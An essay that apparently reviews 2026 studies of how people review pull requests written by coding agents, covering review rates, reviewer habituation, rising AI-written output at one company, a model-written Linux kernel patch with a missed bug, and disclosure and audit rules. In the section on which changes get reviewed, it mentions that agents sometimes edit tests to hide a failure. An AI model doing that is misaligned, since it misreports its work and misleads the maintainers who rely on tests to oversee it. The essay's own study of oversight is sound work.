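*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) covers over 2.5 million pull requests from 2,860 public GitHub projects that had received changes from both people and agents. In mid-2025, over half of the agent-written pull requests that these projects merged had received no human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, close to the share for human-written pull requests, which had stayed at about 14%. The median time to merge an agent's pull request rose from about 20 minutes to two or three hours, compared with about eight hours for a person's.

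Maintainers therefore seem to have begun by merging agents' work unchecked and then started to review it much as they review people's. But these figures count a change as reviewed even if the only person who looked at it was the developer who had called the agent. Agarwal and colleagues also worked out who had examined the changes in each project, and averaged the results across projects:

| Who examined the pull request | Agent-written | Human-written |
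|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who called the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The first row is well above 14% because these averages give small projects as much weight as large ones and include the early months.

Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether the developer who called the agent counts as an independent reviewer. That developer was the only person to check 40.1% of agent-written changes. If the agent is a tool, the developer is an author checking their own work, and someone independent reviewed 25% of agent-written changes, compared with 48% of human-written ones. If the agent is the author, the developer is an independent reviewer, and the agents' figure rises to 66%. Agarwal and colleagues consider both readings defensible.

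A developer who reviews code they asked a model to write knows what the code was supposed to do, which a second reviewer may not. But if the request rested on a misunderstanding, the developer is unlikely to notice it.

Projects also chose which agent-written changes to review. Among projects that merged some work unreviewed, nobody had reviewed 69% of agents' changes to tests, 41% of their refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) and 25% of their bug fixes. For human-written changes, the rates ranged only from 8% to 14%. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects judged by risk. Changes to tests seem safe because users never run the tests, but skipping their review is riskier with agents, which sometimes edit tests to hide a failure.

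### How closely reviewers look

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests during about seven months of 2025. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. They also left 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The median time from a pull request's opening to its review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second half.

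Yu and colleagues give three possible explanations for the rise in approvals. Reviewers may have rightly come to trust the agents more. A growing backlog may have pushed them to approve more. Or they may have become habituated, meaning that they stopped looking carefully because earlier changes had been fine. Yu and colleagues favour habituation under a growing workload, mainly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most (correlation −0.56). They argue that reviewers who had merely become more trusting would have inspected the code as closely as before.

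But comments show which faults reviewers chose to mention, not how closely they read. If the code improves, a reviewer who reads every line will also approve more and comment less. The agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of the quality of the agents' code. They found that approvals rose more with a reviewer's experience than with the date, although the two are hard to separate because experience grows over time. Approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient with everyone.

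Agarwal and colleagues describe this result as the opposite of theirs, but the two may be compatible. One concerns whether anyone reviewed a change, and the other what regular reviewers did during review. A project can review more of its agents' work, but less closely. The two sets of records also overlap by only about three months.

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined 2,135 repositories of software for AI research from 224 organisations. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. People reviewed about 80% of merged changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for changes with signs of AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower.

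This gap disappears when repositories are weighted by their number of regular contributors instead of their number of changes, with both rates at about 78% in June 2026. The gap probably comes from repositories that merge many AI-written changes per person.

In early 2024, reviewers left 3.96 comments per thousand lines. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 1.44 for changes with signs of AI use and 1.82 for the others, or 36% and 46% of the earlier rate. Bodkin and colleagues think this may be a sign that reviewers were paying less attention.

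Much of the fall in comments per line comes from longer changes. The study's totals imply that the average reviewed change grew from about 370 lines to about 600 for changes without signs of AI use and 770 for changes with them. Comments per change fell only from about 1.4 to 1.1 in both groups. Reviewers who leave fewer comments on much longer changes have probably read them less closely, although some of the extra lines may be in generated files that need no comment.

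The similarity between the groups is hard to interpret because Bodkin and colleagues could detect AI use only from traces such as a co-author line. Some developers leave no trace, so the "non-AI" group must include some AI-written code.

Accounts that merge very large numbers of changes had the lowest review rates. Bodkin and colleagues found 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in one quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. But in repositories active throughout, the June figure was 44%, so much of the fall comes from newer repositories. The researchers classed these accounts by volume alone and didn't check whether they used AI.

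### A company that doubled its output

None of these records shows whether the software got worse. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs that it had at one software company. The company's chief technology officer had told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Its data covered 802 developers. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

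The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but its number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

Despite this, the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to fix more bugs soon after merging an AI-labelled change. Developers opened more bug fixes in the following week, but they also opened more new features, by a similar margin.

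If models often made serious errors that reviewers couldn't recognise, so much model-written code should have caused visible failures, and developers would have undone more of it. The absence of both is the strongest evidence from review in use in favour of existing practice. He et al. interpret their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

Reverts are a weak sign of how many errors reviewers miss. Developers revert a change only if someone notices the problem, and a security weakness or a slightly wrong calculation can go unnoticed for years. They may also repair a faulty change instead of undoing it. Based on the amount of AI use in April 2026, He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. They couldn't tell whether the additional fixes were for old bugs or new ones.

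Even a complete count of missed errors wouldn't be enough to calculate the catch rate. If changes now contain half as many errors as before, the number of reverts could stay the same while reviewers catch a far smaller share of the errors.

The company had also changed its review practice, so its results don't show how well the old practice would have worked. AI reviewers may have caught the errors that people used to catch. Or human reviewers may never have prevented many reverts, so having them review fewer changes would make little difference to the revert rate.

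Reviewers did scrutinise AI-labelled work. He et al. compared AI-labelled pull requests with others of similar size by the same developer in the same month. After June 2025, the AI-labelled ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge once a person had started reviewing them.

### How practitioners explain it

Agarwal and colleagues couldn't explain the trends from their own records, so they studied what programmers write about review. They collected articles and Reddit threads, used a language model to label the claims in a sample of 3,100, and then built a theory by hand that links 26 factors, such as workload and reviewers' skill.

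One claim in the theory is that reviewers check work less carefully when it looks plausible on the surface. An article in the sample includes the warning that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". Reviewers approve tidy, conventional code faster because they examine it less, so they miss more errors.

Another claim is that reviewers can't recover the intent behind model-written code. With no human author to ask about a strange line, a reviewer may have to work out its purpose from the code itself. This takes longer and can leave the reviewer with no independent statement of what the code should do to check it against. Practitioners also describe this work as draining.

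Scepticism could offset both problems. Reviewers who expect AI-written code to be wrong read it more closely and, according to the theory, catch more errors, but they also take longer. Seeing a tool give different results between runs can make a reviewer more sceptical, while polished code makes them less so.

Agarwal and colleagues rightly present these claims as hypotheses. The sample overrepresents vocal early adopters, includes articles by companies that sell review tools, and may contain text written by models. Nobody counted how many errors the sceptical and trusting reviewers found. In an experiment by Khojah and colleagues, an AI label made people look at code for longer, which fits the claim about scepticism, but the experiment didn't measure errors either. The claim about lost intent is probably too strong when the original request survives, because a reviewer can at least compare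 the code with it.

Under the theory, shallow reviews would also leave reviewers less able to spot errors later, because they learn a codebase partly by reading changes carefully. The catch rate could then keep falling even after the workload stopped growing.

### A kernel patch whose origin the maintainer did not know

In June 2025, Sasha Levin told a conference that a language model had written an entire patch credited to him in version 6.15 of the Linux kernel, including its description (Corbet, 2025, *Supporting kernel development with large language models*). Levin had reviewed and tested the patch, which replaced a hand-built hash table, a structure for looking up items quickly, with the kernel's standard version.

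On the day the article appeared, a reader pointed out that the patch had also dropped a marker, `__read_mostly`. This marker tells the compiler to store rarely changed data together, which can make a program faster. The kernel has a version of the standard table that keeps the marker, but the model hadn't used it.

The maintainer who had accepted the patch, who comments on LWN as nevets, learned from the article that a model had written the patch. nevets wrote that knowing this would have prompted a deeper look, which would have exposed the bug. In another comment, *ReviewGPT* (2025), nevets explained that the missing marker hadn't seemed suspicious because Levin wouldn't have removed it lightly without saying so.

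When an expert colleague makes a change without explaining it, a reviewer reasonably assumes there was a reason. The model's error was not particularly strange. Another reader thought a person could have made it too, though less easily, and noted that it hardly affected speed. The review failed because the maintainer trusted Levin's judgement on a line Levin hadn't written.

nevets said this only after someone else had found the bug, so it is uncertain whether a deeper look would really have caught it. Levin knew that a model had written the patch, and had also written the standard hash table himself, yet he missed the error too. Knowing where the code came from was therefore not enough.

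### What project rules ask for

nevets later called the missing marker a red herring and said that the real issue was transparency. Kernel developers have used programs to generate patches for years, but they normally say so in the description. nevets also includes the script, so that others can check it.

Corbet reported that by August 2025 kernel developers were discussing how to label AI-written patches. Most wanted the patch itself to name the tool. Steve Rostedt said this could help developers find patterns in the bugs a particular tool introduces, which would let them build the kind of checklist Fagan's inspectors used.

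The developers had more trouble deciding how much AI use should require a label. Levin asked whether code completion should count. Rostedt suggested disclosure whenever AI creates an algorithm, but that rule might not have covered Levin's patch, which only replaced one table with another. Mark Brown expected some people to use the tools without disclosing it, whatever the rules were.

Projects have since adopted different rules. The kernel's guidelines make contributors responsible for understanding what they submit, and most of the projects Yang and colleagues studied set conditions such as disclosure or proof of testing. QEMU, a program that emulates computers, had already banned nearly all model-written contributions. Disclosure helps reviewers decide how closely to read a change, but not which errors to look for.

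Bodkin and colleagues propose a stricter rule for companies that develop the most advanced AI. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they could. In a fictional example, coworkers have reviewed every pull request for a program that ranks experiments, but its developers give the wrong answer when an auditor asks how it treats runs that stopped early.

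The auditors could discover a widespread problem by checking only a small sample. If a quarter of all work would fail an audit, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. No company has tried the scheme. The audits would test whether people understand the work, not whether the work is correct.

### Unfamiliar errors or too little attention

Review can fail because a reviewer reads a faulty line without recognising the error, or because nobody reads the line closely. Better checklists could help with unfamiliar errors, but a team with too much to read needs more reviewers, fewer changes or more automated checks.

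Volume alone could greatly increase the number of errors that get past reviewers. Suppose reviewers at the company that He and colleagues studied catch 30% of the errors in any change they review, whether a person or a model wrote it. If the share of changes they review falls from 89% to 68%, the share of all errors they catch falls from about 27% to about 20%. If the company also produces 3.1 times as many changes, with the same number of errors in each, about 247 errors get past human reviewers for every 73 that did before. This could happen even if all the errors were of familiar kinds, though AI reviewers and tests would catch some of them.

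Review records can show that nobody reviewed a change and can suggest that reviewers are overloaded. Bodkin and colleagues found that comments also fell on changes with no sign of AI use, which fits overload better than unfamiliar errors. Yu and colleagues found a rise in approvals that was specific to agents, so general overload can't fully explain it. The rise could come from habituation, justified trust or better code.

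None of these records can isolate unfamiliar errors. If a reviewer approves a faulty change without comment, the record looks the same whether they skimmed it or read every line and didn't recognise the mistake. Researchers could try to tell these cases apart by asking new reviewers to read a sample of merged changes with no time limit. If the new reviewers found an error, the original reviewer had probably read too quickly. Errors that the new reviewers also missed, and that only later failures or tests revealed, might be unfamiliar ones. The sample would have to include human-written changes, because people also make errors that careful readers miss.

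Something similar happened by accident with Levin's patch. After Corbet's article drew attention to it, a reader found the error within hours, without a new kind of check. But that reader also knew a model had written the patch.
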